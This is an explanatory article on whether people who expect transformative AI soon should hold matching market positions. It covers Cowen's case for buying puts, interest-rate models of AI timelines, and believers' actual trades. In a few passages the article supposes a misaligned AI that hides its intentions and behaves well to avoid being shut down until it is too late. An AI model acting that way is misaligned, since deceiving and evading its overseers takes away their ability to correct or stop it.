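# "What's the trade?": asking believers in short AI timelines for their market positions

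## The demand for a trade and Tyler Cowen's challenge

In financial markets, "What's the trade?" is a standard reply to anyone who states a confident view of the future. It means "What position follows from that view?" A position is what an investor holds or owes, which determines what they gain or lose when prices move. During the 2020s, economists began asking this of people with short timelines, who think that transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) will probably arrive within about ten years. Many of these people also fear that such AI could kill everyone. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has pressed them hardest. Since 2024, he has argued that people with that fear should own something that pays off when markets fall, and that hardly any of them do.

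The question concerns both what positions a single believer should hold and what market prices reveal about the beliefs of investors in general. These are separate issues, and Cowen's posts move between them.

### Why traders ask

Investors make their living by acting on views, so a view that suggests no action is of little use to them. In an interview published as *The Researcher*, a macroeconomic analyst recalls asking every job candidate at the bank Credit Suisse which single trade they would do to get rich that day. The answer revealed a candidate's basic ideas and ambition, since someone whose favourite trade could make only 2 percent would never become a major trader. The academic who wrote the foreword to *Inside the House of Money*, a book about hedge fund traders, gave the keynote at a hedge fund conference in Barcelona in 2004 and found that the managers regarded big-picture talk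 about the American empire as entertainment. The real business came the next day, when they explained to one another exactly how to make money from particular transactions.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer and former trader, treats having a market position as a condition for giving an opinion. *Nassim Nicholas Taleb* (Hopkins, 2020) reprints his story of a television discussion about Microsoft, in which he declined to give an opinion because he neither owned the company's shares nor stood to gain from their fall.

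A related idea is that betting discourages people from making claims they don't believe. In 2012 the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model favoured Barack Obama's re-election, offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the New York Times objected. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Cowen. He argued that "a bet costs the bullshitter more than the non-bullshitter", so willingness to bet signals honest belief. He added that Silver should accept either side of a modest bet at the odds his model implied, then between 3 and 4 to 1. A forecaster who does this has an interest in making an accurate forecast but not in who wins the election.

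Cowen has long been unenthusiastic about personal bets. His colleague Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2009), quoted Cowen's worry that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Cowen suggested that scholars might disclose their investments instead: "Those portfolios are their real bets." Caplan replied that a portfolio bears on only a narrow range of questions, tightly bundled together. The same difficulty applies to AI, since a fall in share prices can have many causes.

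### Long, short and put

Investors with a long position gain when a price rises, while those with a short position gain when it falls. To go short, an investor borrows a share, sells it for, say, $100, and later buys one back to return to the lender. The investor makes $60 if the price has dropped to $40 but loses $200 if it has climbed to $300, and the possible loss has no limit.

Buying an option does cap the loss, because the buyer pays a fixed premium at the start and can lose no more than that. A put option pays if a price falls below a set level, and a call option pays if it rises above one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund holding shares in many large companies trades at $100, and that a one-year put with a set level of $60 costs 50 cents. If the fund ends the year at $60 or higher, the put expires worthless. If the fund ends at $30, the put pays $30, sixty times the premium.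 An investor who had spent $5,000 on 10,000 such puts would collect $300,000. Traders call this put far "out of the money" because the fund must fall a long way before the put pays at expiry. The buyer can also sell the put before then. If the fund falls to $75 in a panic with months still to run, other investors will usually pay well over 50 cents for the put.

Most people who buy puts do not expect a crash. The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* describes investors buying puts as AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, to protect gains they had already made. Such a purchase is a hedge, a position that offsets a risk in the investor's other holdings.

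A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price. A bond that repays $100 in a year and costs $95 yields about 5.3 percent; if its price falls to $90, it yields about 11 percent. The real interest rate is the yield minus expected inflation, so if expected inflation is 3 percent, the $95 bond offers a real return of about 2.3 percent.

According to the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), prices already reflect public information, so trading on it earns no systematic excess return. "What's the trade?" draws much of its force from this hypothesis. Someone who argues from published evidence that AI will upend the economy and that investors have missed this is claiming that prices are wrong, and a person who knows which prices are wrong has something to buy or sell. But a forecast can also agree with the market. Caplan makes this point in Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically*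 (2021), his answer to what he calls Cowen's "nuclear option", the question of why anyone so foresighted does not own a successful hedge fund. Caplan argues that a person who predicts that unemployment will fall to 4 percent may have no reason to buy shares, because share prices may already reflect that fall. The same person could still profitably bet against a neighbour who disagrees.

### Three beliefs about AI

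Concern about AI usually contains at least three beliefs, which would lead an investor to different trades. People who demand a trade often treat this concern as a single belief.

For someone who believes only that AI will soon be very capable, the natural trade is to buy shares in companies that build AI or supply its makers, such as the chip designer Nvidia. Even this trade assumes that the companies will keep the profits instead of losing them to competition, and that their share prices do not already reflect the expected progress.

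Someone who believes AI will greatly raise economic growth has reason to hold a broad range of shares, not just those of a few technology companies, or to buy calls on a share index. They also have reason not to hold long-term bonds, if people who expect to be richer save less and so drive interest rates up.

The belief that AI may kill everyone does not by itself make clear how to invest, because no position pays its owner after extinction. A put or a short would pay if prices fell first, but someone who expected to die without warning would do better to spend their savings sooner.

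Most people who worry about AI hold all three beliefs, in varying strengths. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), which reposts an essay from the blog Model Thinking, contrasts Cowen's advice to go short with the opposite advice, to buy AI-related shares because AI must become very powerful before it can cause a catastrophe. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment tips. He followed one, "Buy Nvidia", and made money. Some of these people recommend large purchases of out-of-the-money calls on index funds. He argues that the risk of extinction drives their views on policy, while the expected jump in capability dominates their view of markets, so for an investor the opposite of their position is the claim that AI is a bubble. He finds it "a little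 embarrassing" that their outlook is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

Cowen's challenge is to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He does not dispute that AI will become more capable. He answered "Not much" in The Free Press when asked in the summer of 2026 what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI.

### Cowen's case from 2023 to 2026

Cowen first made his case without mentioning markets, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution in March 2023. He called AI a truly transformational technology and argued that its consequences are as impossible to foresee as those of the printing press were when it was new. He therefore thought the right response to predictions of extinction was "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He also argued that intelligent people talk themselves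 into pessimism because destruction is easier to picture than a future in which everything works together, so the longer they argue about an open future, the darker it looks to them. He still supported AI safety work and had funded some of it.

The essay has a weak point. Even if each specific scenario is unlikely, a broad class of them may be likely, because small probabilities add up. Agnosticism about how AI might go wrong therefore does not show that it probably won't.

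In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (October 2024), Cowen turned to finance. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do the most good by careful reasoning, and many of them rank AI among the gravest dangers. Cowen praised their ability to master new fields but said he had never met one who understood finance at a comparable level. When he asked whether they had thought about being short the market, he heard answers he called "first-order wrong", meaning replies made to dispose of the question without much thought. He listed ten without refuting them, though most of the refutations follow from his other remarks.

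Some of the ten responses, such as "Why should I have to gamble?", treat a short position as a reckless bet. Cowen's answer is that for a person with these views, a put would be a hedge. Others say that the believer does not know how to go short. Cowen found this odd in people who expect AI to outthink humanity soon, since none of them proposed asking an AI for help. Two more cite profits on Nvidia shares, which support the belief that AI will be capable but have no bearing on the belief that it will be catastrophic. The most serious responses are about timing. The believer does not know when the world will end, or expects it to end too suddenly for anyone to collect. In an addendum, Cowen replied that a pessimist can keep buying puts with a small percentage of their wealth, without borrowing. He wrote that he only needed to assume that "the end of world is bearish for prices at some point".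 That point comes when people recognise that doom may be coming, well before it arrives.

That same month he used the timing objection to argue against the believers. Several of them had told him at a conference in Berkeley that the end would come as a complete surprise, because an advanced AI would hide its intentions. *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* argues that they are in effect predicting that their own ideas will spread no further. Prices move when some investors change their minds, so if share prices will not fall even partly in advance, neither the passage of time nor any event along the way will persuade those investors. Cowen asked why anyone should hold the view now if twenty more years of evidence and argument will convince nobody else. In response to the objection that money is useless to people who are about to die, he suggested sending the profits to Somalia to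 relieve suffering there in the years that remain.

This is Cowen's best argument, because it rests on the believers' own account of the future and doesn't depend on markets being wise. Its weakness is the assumption that prices would fall as more investors were persuaded. An investor convinced that AI brings a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an enormous boom might well buy more shares, so the idea could spread widely while prices rose.

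The science writer Tom Chivers took roughly this line in 2026. He wrote that shorting was a terrible idea because his median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, and that it was pointless given the real risk that AI would kill everyone. Cowen made his most practical proposal in his August 2026 reply, *Mistakes in financial economics*. He argued that a person in Chivers's position should stay long with most of their portfolio and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts far out of the money. Many of the bad scenarios, and perhaps almost all of them, include intermediate stages of great worry and catastrophe, when the owner could cash in well before everyone dies. If the fear proves groundless, the owner will have paid for insurance by mistake.

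The proposal answers Chivers's first objection, since someone who owns both shares and puts still gains from a boom, minus the premiums. The second objection depends on whether those intermediate stages would occur. One believer replied on Twitter that they would not, because AI systems would already control all infrastructure by the time any human started to worry. Cowen quoted the remark in a follow-up that month, *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), and pointed out that the person who wrote it was a human who was already worried. He argued that it is strange to see the danger coming and yet assume that nobody else will notice as cyberincidents multiply. He added that a believer who pays for puts out of savings and then dies suddenly has given up no consumption by buying them. In response to objections from the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he wrote that a believer who cannot say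 which shares to short must not think the risk very systemic, and that uncertainty over timing does not require options that last ten years.

### Why shorts count for more than long positions

Cowen asks believers not to answer him with a list of the shares they own. He calls those "easy bets" because someone who is totally wrong about AI can hold them and still earn the normal return for the risk. He wants to see their short positions: "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul." Cowen is applying Tabarrok's logic to a portfolio. A sceptic gives up nothing by owning an index fund, so owning one does not distinguish a believer from anyone else. Someone who buys puts loses the premium every year that the market holds up, so only a person who takes a crash seriously will keep buying them.

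The contrast is less sharp than Cowen makes it. The calls that Yglesias's acquaintances recommend also expire worthless if their buyers are wrong, so by Cowen's own test buying them shows real conviction, though about a boom. Buying puts is also weaker evidence of belief than he suggests. The economist Noah Smith, whom *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes in reply to Tabarrok, observed that one cannot infer a belief from a single bet without looking at the whole portfolio, because the bet may offset some other risk, just as people insure houses that they do not expect to burn down. A believer who followed Cowen's advice would show that they gave a crash some modest probability, and the puts would also pay in an ordinary recession. Cowen does not ask anyone to bet on balance that the market will fall. He cites the trader Victor Niederhoffer's view that an investor should never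 be net short, with more riding on a fall than on a rise, and says that his own view is not so different.

### Inconsistent, or wrong?

Cowen draws two conclusions from believers' failure to buy puts. The first is that their investments are inconsistent with their stated beliefs. This criticism applies to someone who expects years of visible, worsening disasters, thinks markets are ignoring them, and can afford the premiums, but still buys no protection. It is much weaker against someone who expects catastrophe without warning. Cowen calls that view "obviously absurd", but concedes that it is "not logically self-contradictory in the narrow sense". Whether the puts would earn back their cost is a separate question.

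Cowen also concludes that the forecast of catastrophe is probably wrong, but the believers' inconsistency can't establish that. A doctor who smokes may be right about the dangers of tobacco. People leave risks uninsured out of inertia, distaste for finance or confusion, and none of this affects how AI will behave. Cowen suggests that the believers' "own intuitions realize" that things won't be so bad. This is a guess about their psychology, and even if it's correct, their intuitions could be mistaken.

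Cowen also has a separate argument for this conclusion, based on market prices. He wrote in 2024 that once people think seriously about going short, they begin to see the market as a referendum on predictions of doom, and that prices offer those predictions "zero support". One of the ten answers he dismissed, "Did the stock market predict Hitler and WWII?", is a fair reason to doubt that calm prices mean a safe future. It is still a poor excuse for owning no puts, since puts will be cheap if the market fails to price in disasters. Cowen's agnosticism of 2023 raises the same doubt about prices, because if nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical technology, investors can't either.

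Another problem is which market price to look at. Share prices reflect both hopes of a boom and fears of a catastrophe, so a high index could mean strong hopes, weak fears or both. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked instead at long-term real interest rates. They argue that these rates would rise if people expected short timelines, whether or not they thought AI would serve human purposes.

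## The argument from real interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted *AGI and the EMH* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 January 2023. They concluded from the low real interest rates of the time that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether beneficial or deadly, within about 30 years. They turned the post into a working paper that November and have revised it since. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that the 2026 version still argues that the prospect of either kind of AI would raise long-term real rates.

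### How growth and extinction affect interest rates

The argument starts from consumption smoothing, people's preference for steady living standards. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. If most people expect this, more want to borrow than to lend, so the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend.

Economists express this in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

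r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period and g is the annual growth of consumption over that period. People discount the future at the rate ρ (rho), because they are impatient or because they may not live to see it. The symbol σ (sigma) measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. It is roughly the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value to them when their consumption rises by 1 percent.

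The rule comes from a person's choice between spending a dollar today and lending it for a year. Suppose σ is 1, ρ is 1 percent, and the person's consumption will grow by 30 percent over the year. An extra dollar next year will then be worth only 1/1.30 as much as a dollar today, or about 77 cents, and impatience lowers that value slightly. Lending is worthwhile only if 1 + r is at least 1.01 × 1.30, so r must be at least about 31 percent. With growth of 2 percent, the same calculation gives 3 percent. The paper's figure of 30 percent comes from the researcher Tom Davidson, who uses it as the threshold for "explosive growth". Real rates in the paper's data had never gone above 5 percent.

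Extinction risk enters through ρ. Suppose that consumption will not grow, but that humanity has a 10 percent chance of dying out within the year. A lender then has only a 90 percent chance of being alive to be repaid. To compensate, 1 + r must be at least 1.01/0.9, so r must be about 12 percent. Expecting AI to cause either rapid growth or extinction therefore raises the real interest rate.

This result assumes, among other things, that people know how fast consumption will grow. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the first working paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish show that uncertainty lowers the rate, because people save in case things go badly. For lognormal growth, they subtract σ²/2 times the variance of growth. If σ is 1 and the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points, this lowers the rate by 2 points. The risk of disasters that ruin people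 without killing them lowers rates for the same reason. The argument therefore applies to fear of extinction but not to fear of the intermediate catastrophes that Cowen wants believers to insure against.

The argument also requires that growth make an extra dollar less valuable. This would not happen if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's, since a boom that lifted everyone equally would leave the comparison unchanged. The economist Philip Trammell argues that new goods could also keep money valuable. A rider in Genghis Khan's horde could buy little with an extra dollar except another horse, whereas people who expect AI to produce life-extending medicine may want to save for it. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), Halperin called this one of the two or three best arguments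 against his thesis. He replied that interest rates have historically been higher when growth was higher, even though new goods kept appearing, and that people in an economy growing by 30 percent a year could probably afford life extension without having saved for it. The second reply depends on a guess about what life extension would cost. Neither exception affects the argument about extinction.

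Corporate borrowing can also raise rates. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that borrowing to build data centres was probably already doing so, and mentioned a bond of about $27 billion issued by Meta.

### The 2023 calculation

Chow and colleagues calculated what rates would be under particular forecasts, using a version of the formula that allows for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. They took their main forecast from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when computers would match the computing power of the human brain. In a smoothed version of her 2022 forecast, the chance of transformative AI arriving was 2 percent in each year until 2030, 3 percent a year through 2036 and 4 percent a year through 2052. They assumed a 15 percent chance that the AI would be misaligned, pursuing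 goals its makers did not intend, and would kill everyone. Otherwise it would raise economic growth from 1.8 to 30 percent a year.

With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gave a real rate of 2.8 percent. Under Cotra's timelines, the 30-year rate was 5.9 percent. The actual 30-year rate in the United States at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. The authors also tried longer and shorter timelines:

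| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the model's 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45 percent by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50 percent by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50 percent by 2027 | 13.0 points |

Raising the chance of misalignment from 0 to 100 percent moved the result under Cotra's timelines only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. A bond payment is worth nothing to people who have died and very little to people who have become enormously rich, so the rate depends mostly on the chance that neither happens. Cotra's yearly figures imply a 37 percent chance that transformative AI will not have arrived after 30 years. If its arrival meant certain extinction, a 30-year bond would have value only in those cases. Buyers would want about 3.4 percent a year in compensation, which compounds with the 2.8 percent to give 6.3 percent.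 If AI were certain to be beneficial, the rate would be slightly lower, because the payment would still have some value to people at the very start of the boom.

The fair comparison is between 5.9 and 2.8 percent, because the model's rate was too high even without AI. The authors attributed this error to the model's simplicity, including its omission of precautionary saving. But a model that is off by 1.2 points in ordinary conditions cannot be used to distinguish a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 from no chance at all. It is much more informative about very short timelines. Adding 6.5 points to the actual rate of 1.6 percent gives 8.1 percent, well above anything in the authors' data. Halperin similarly said in his Mercatus Center interview, recorded on 31 March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, that rates were evidence against growth of 30 percent any time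 soon, but that an expected rise in growth to 5 percent would be hard to detect in them.

### Evidence on growth, death and saving

Most earlier studies of real rates took the yields of ordinary bonds and subtracted an estimate of expected inflation, usually extrapolated from past inflation. Chow and colleagues preferred bonds whose payments rise with inflation, such as US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), because their yields measure the real rate more directly. For the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they compared the real rate at a given time with average economic growth over the following ten years. For the United States and Britain, they also used periods of 15 and 20 years. Faster growth tended to follow higher real rates.

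This is weak evidence, as the authors acknowledged. The periods overlap, the four economies tend to grow and slow together, and a correlation does not show that expected growth caused the higher rates. The US data began only in 1999, so they contained just two separate ten-year periods. None of the four countries came anywhere near explosive growth, so applying the pattern to AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

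The working paper added a test using forecaster surveys from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts, real rates usually rose too. Across the regressions, a one-point rise in expected growth went with a rise of 0.2 to 1 point in the real rate, with an average of 0.53. This coefficient corresponds to σ in the Ramsey rule. Even with σ at 0.53, growth of 30 percent would imply a real rate of about 17 percent, so the argument holds even if the link is much weaker than first assumed. However, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates, so other causes could easily hide a modest effect of AI.

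To show that higher growth expectations cause higher rates, the authors planned to use announcements of new patents as unexpected good news about growth. The paper's introduction lists this test as part of the evidence, but the section on it consists only of the words "In progress". The abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, still makes the causal claim. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) describe the 2026 version more cautiously, as finding a positive correlation across countries between real rates and both expected and actual growth. They note that earlier research, which often used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a modest or even negative relationship.

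Nobody can measure how real rates respond to extinction risk, because there is no record of how that risk has changed. The argument relies instead on studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, and people in areas that received it saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. A third study found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

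These studies support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. They do not show that a whole country's interest rate would rise, and an education that takes years to pay off is a very different investment from a government bond. The studies may also understate the effect of extinction risk, since a person facing an early death can still save for their children.

### Why the authors don't use share prices

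In an appendix to their post, Chow and colleagues called it "simply futile" to extract AI timelines from share prices. Their main reason is that share prices reflect both hopes and fears about AI. Even if AI is beneficial, its makers might not keep the profits. OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and a government might seize a company that built transformative AI. OpenAI was also privately owned, so investors' expectations of its success might not affect any index of public companies.

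Higher interest rates could also reduce share prices, because they raise the rate at which investors discount future profits. A company that earns $10 a year forever is worth $200 at a discount rate of 5 percent. If AI triples its profits but raises the discount rate to 20 percent, the company is worth only $150. In standard models, faster growth lowers average share prices if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (the reciprocal of σ) is below one, and raises them if it is above one. The authors state this rule backwards, but their working paper gives a correct example, in which an elasticity of 0.1 makes share prices fall strongly. Economists disagree about whether the elasticity is above or below one. The authors' 2023 regressions implied an elasticity of almost two, but Halperin told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that the paper's estimates suggested a value below one.

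One commenter on the appendix defended chip makers' shares as a gauge, as long as they are compared with the rest of the market. Higher interest rates affect other companies too, so the comparison removes much of the discounting problem, and most large chip makers are publicly traded. But the comparison still cannot show whether investors fear extinction. By 2025 Halperin had softened his position, saying that share prices might be informative but needed more assumptions to interpret.

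### Long timelines or wrong prices

The authors concluded in 2023 that either transformative AI was probably decades away, as low rates suggested, or investors were badly mistaken and rates were too low. People with short timelines should revise their beliefs if markets are right, and have a chance to profit if markets are wrong.

Chow and colleagues favoured the first explanation because they regard the efficient market hypothesis as a reasonable starting point. One of their examples is Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND research institute in the 1950s, who inferred from a surge in lithium producers' share prices that the hydrogen bomb contained lithium. This shows that prices can reflect hidden facts about a weapon that already exists, but forecasting a technology decades ahead is much harder. One commenter on the post argued that traders had no probability of transformative AI in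 mind, so prices could not reveal one. Halperin later said that very few people in finance had been thinking about the subject at the time. Chow and colleagues could answer that investors who ignore an important probability are missing profits that others could take, which leads back to their second explanation.

A third explanation is that the theory connecting AI to interest rates is wrong. The authors cite the economist Eugene Fama's point that anyone who compares actual prices with "correct" ones is testing their theory of correct prices along with the market. Some economists have built models in which AI lowers rates. In one by Caleb Maresca, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth reaches 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls almost to zero.

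The authors' claims were fairly measured. They called their argument the best existing "outside view" of AI timelines, meaning a forecast based on general patterns instead of detailed knowledge of the technology. They also called it "only one model among a mixture of models". They answered "Probably!" to their own question of whether people should update on the fact that markets did not expect very short timelines.

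### Shorting bonds and borrowing

For readers who still believed that markets were wrong, the post recommended betting that real rates would rise. The simplest way is to short long-term government bonds or own fewer of them. The post mentions that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds.

A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. The authors gave the example of a fund of long-term TIPS with a duration of 20. If rates rose by 3 points, roughly the increase that Cotra's timelines implied, the fund would lose about 60 percent of its value, and an investor who had shorted it would gain that amount. As the authors recognised, this rule of thumb overstates the loss when rates rise a lot. For example, the price of a single payment due in 20 years would fall by about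 44 percent if its yield rose from 1.6 to 4.6 percent.

They used the same method to estimate how much money was at stake. Privately held US government bonds were worth about $17 trillion and had an average duration of about four years, so a 3-point rise in rates would reduce their value by 12 percent, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run would account for slightly more than half of that loss. Counting only those bonds and rounding down, they arrived at $1 trillion. Bondholders as a group would lose this amount, and any one investor could capture only a small part of it.

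The authors warned that the trade was risky. Rates might fall first and force the investor to close the position at a loss. The trade would also fail if AI killed everyone before the market noticed the danger, though they thought this required both a very sudden takeover and a great deal of scepticism about markets.

Their other recommendation, to borrow now, does not depend on market prices ever coming to reflect short timelines. They imagine someone who sees a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year and who otherwise expects the same income as this year. If this person borrows $10 at an interest rate of zero, the expected repayment is only $5, because there is a 50 percent chance that nobody will be left to repay it. At a rate of 100 percent, the debt would be $20 and the expected repayment $10. Borrowing is therefore attractive at any rate below 100 percent. By the same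 reasoning, the break-even rate is only about 11 percent for someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within the year, and about 3 percent for someone who sees a 3 percent chance, which would rule out borrowing on most credit cards.

The authors joke that the money could pay for "wild parties", but suggest using it for philanthropy, such as AI safety research. They call this "impatient philanthropy", in contrast to Trammell's case for "patient philanthropy", in which donors invest money for a long time before giving it away. A long loan at a fixed rate also resembles a short position in bonds, since the borrower gains if rates later rise.

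Borrowers who survive must still repay in full. In the authors' example, borrowers' incomes will not have grown if the world does not end, so each additional loan would leave them poorer. The authors therefore say that when rates are too low, a believer should be more willing to borrow, or should at least save less, but they do not recommend borrowing as much as possible.

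## Whether a believer can profit from a trade or a bet

Many believers reply to Cowen that no trade can reward them for being right, because nobody will be alive to spend the winnings. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who then ran a hedge fund, made a broader version of this point in "The Optimistic Thought Experiment", an essay in the February/March 2008 issue of the Hoover Institution's Policy Review. He thought globalization might end in worldwide anarchy or tyranny instead of prosperity, as excerpts in Foresight Institute's *Peter Thiel on technology and globalization* show. He put his advice to investors in the subtitle, "In the Long Run, There are No Good Bets Against Globalization", which is quoted in *Peter Thiel's Optimistic Thought Experiment* (2008). Winning such a bet is no use if the world falls apart, so an investor may as well prepare for success.

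Extinction is an even clearer case, since anarchy would leave some people alive to trade. If most investors reasoned as Thiel did, share prices would mainly reflect the futures in which people survive, so high prices would be poor evidence of safety.

### How much warning a put needs

Suppose, as an invented example, that a one-year put costs $1 and pays $30 if the market halves. The put breaks even if the chance of the market halving that year is one in 30, or 3.33 percent. If ordinary crashes account for 2 percentage points of that, a buyer who sees no added risk from AI expects to get back 60 cents for each dollar spent. For the put to break even, the stage of widespread fear that Cowen predicts would have to add the other 1.33 points.

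Suppose a believer sees a 4 percent yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. The put breaks even only if catastrophes supply the missing 1.33 points, so one third of them must halve the market first, early enough for the owner to collect the money and use it. If the money comes so late that it is worth only half as much to the owner, the share rises to two thirds. For a believer who sees a 10 percent yearly chance, only about 13 percent of catastrophes would have to halve the market early enough. At 1 percent, the put loses money on average even if all of them do.

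People often buy insurance even when it loses money on average, because it pays out when they need the money most. A believer might likewise accept a lower share, but someone with a few months to live may have little use for $150,000. The put makes more sense for a believer who would give the money to a last effort to prevent the catastrophe.

Believers who expect no warning usually imagine an AI system that behaves well to avoid being shut down, until people can no longer do so. Until then it might be making companies richer, so share prices could be at a record high on the last day. Even if visible disasters come first, as Cowen expects, they may not halve the market, especially if AI is also raising profits.

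The Covid-19 pandemic is a partial precedent. In early 2020, anyone who took the reports from China seriously had weeks to buy puts before American shares fell by about a third. This supports Cowen, since investors ignored a public warning and then panicked while nearly everyone was still alive to collect on a bet. But that fall would not have triggered the put in the example. A believer who sees a 4 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, and thinks one in ten catastrophes would halve the market in time for the put to pay out, expects only 72 cents back per dollar and can consistently decline to buy it.

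### Money that arrives too late to matter

Transformative AI could also make a profit useless by making everyone rich. One critic of Chow and colleagues illustrates this with a machine that will pay $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then its owner will be either dead or too rich to care about $100. The machine is therefore worth nothing to whoever owns it on the last day, so nobody should buy it at any earlier time, except in the hope of reselling it to a more foolish buyer.

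The critic argues that the same reasoning undermines the recommendation to short bonds. The trade pays only if ordinary savers realise long before AI arrives that it is coming, and respond by saving less. They might instead save more, for fear of losing their jobs. A believer would do better to spend more now. But the world's assets are worth at least $500 trillion, so even a billionaire's spending would have no visible effect on interest rates. Perhaps tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save before rates moved. The critic concludes that rates can stay low even if the best-informed investors expect AI soon.

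This is a stronger objection to reading beliefs from interest rates than to making the trade. The machine pays only after AI arrives, but a short position in bonds gains whenever yields rise. A believer who expects transformative AI in ten years would have seven years to spend the profit if yields rose in the third. The critic also assumed, for the sake of argument, that savings would lose nearly all their value. Another participant in the discussion replied that many investors with short timelines expect property to keep some value in at least some futures. They buy AI shares and like cheap 30-year mortgages.

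A commenter on the appendix by Chow and colleagues made a related point, which they admitted was overstated. The commenter argued that clients reward analysts for finding mispriced shares, but that "no quant will be paid" to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 or 10 percent so that clients know whether to spend their savings. The commenter therefore expected markets to price shares correctly relative to one another but not to set the right interest rate.

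Bond funds employ people to forecast interest rates, and these forecasters would profit from predicting a general rush to spend. To predict one, they need to know what other savers will come to fear, whether or not the fear is justified. They have little reason to study a danger that savers may not notice until it is too late.

### Buying AI shares

Other believers answer the demand for a trade by recommending bets that prices will rise. Besides Nvidia shares and index calls, the safety advocates who advised Yglesias suggested taking a job at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and getting shares as part of the pay. He did not follow that tip but says it would have paid off well.

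The exact chance of extinction can matter a great deal to buyers of calls. Yglesias thinks that it matters mathematically but that only financial professionals need to care about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a call costs $1 and pays $5 in a boom, which a believer considers 50 percent likely. The call returns $2.38 on average if extinction would keep the believer from collecting in 5 percent of booms, but only 38 cents if it would do so in 85 percent of them.

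Even someone who expects no unusual profit from AI shares may want them as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper by Andrew Chen, models a sudden jump in AI productivity that destroys the typical investor's wages and reduces their consumption. Much of the ownership of the businesses that would gain from the jump is not for sale, so investors buy publicly traded AI shares as a partial substitute, which pushes up the price. In the model, a 1 percent chance of such a jump gives AI shares roughly twice the price-to-dividend ratio of other shares. The actual gap in valuations is of similar size, though expectations of fast growth in AI profits could also explain it.

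The model gives another reason to treat forecasts separately from trades. A household that cannot insure itself may rationally want to block AI even when the good outcome is more likely than the bad one. Such a household could hold AI shares and support a ban on AI without contradicting itself.

For most workers, owning AI shares would insure only a small part of their lost income. Someone who earns $80,000 a year needs about $2 million to replace that income at a 4 percent return. Even if AI shares rose fivefold, that person would have to own $400,000 of them before the rise.

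Cowen's complaint about easy bets is a fair objection to offering AI shares as proof of a belief in doom, but it does not show that the shares are a bad investment for the believer.

### What believers have done

Some believers have done more than own shares. Paul Christiano shorted 30-year government bonds, which follows directly from the argument about interest rates. His return depends on when he opened and closed the position. Someone who shorted long-term TIPS when Chow and colleagues published their post in January 2023, and held the position until March 2026, would have gained roughly 23 percent before costs, because the 30-year real yield rose from about 1.6 to 2.75 percent.

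Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a much larger bet. In 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page forecast of rapid AI progress, and founded a hedge fund with the same name. *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金* (胡, 2026) reports that the fund borrowed to buy shares in chip makers, power suppliers and data centre operators, and shorted some software and chip companies. On 24 July 2026 Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had returned 439 percent after fees in the first half of the year. AI shares were falling at the time, and he called this a rare chance to buy.

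Within a week the fund nearly collapsed. As the shares it held fell, the banks that had lent to it demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise the money, which pushed prices down further. In a letter to investors, he compared the process to a bank run. Fortune (2026) reports that the hedge fund Citadel then bought most of his publicly traded holdings for more than 10 percent below their market value.

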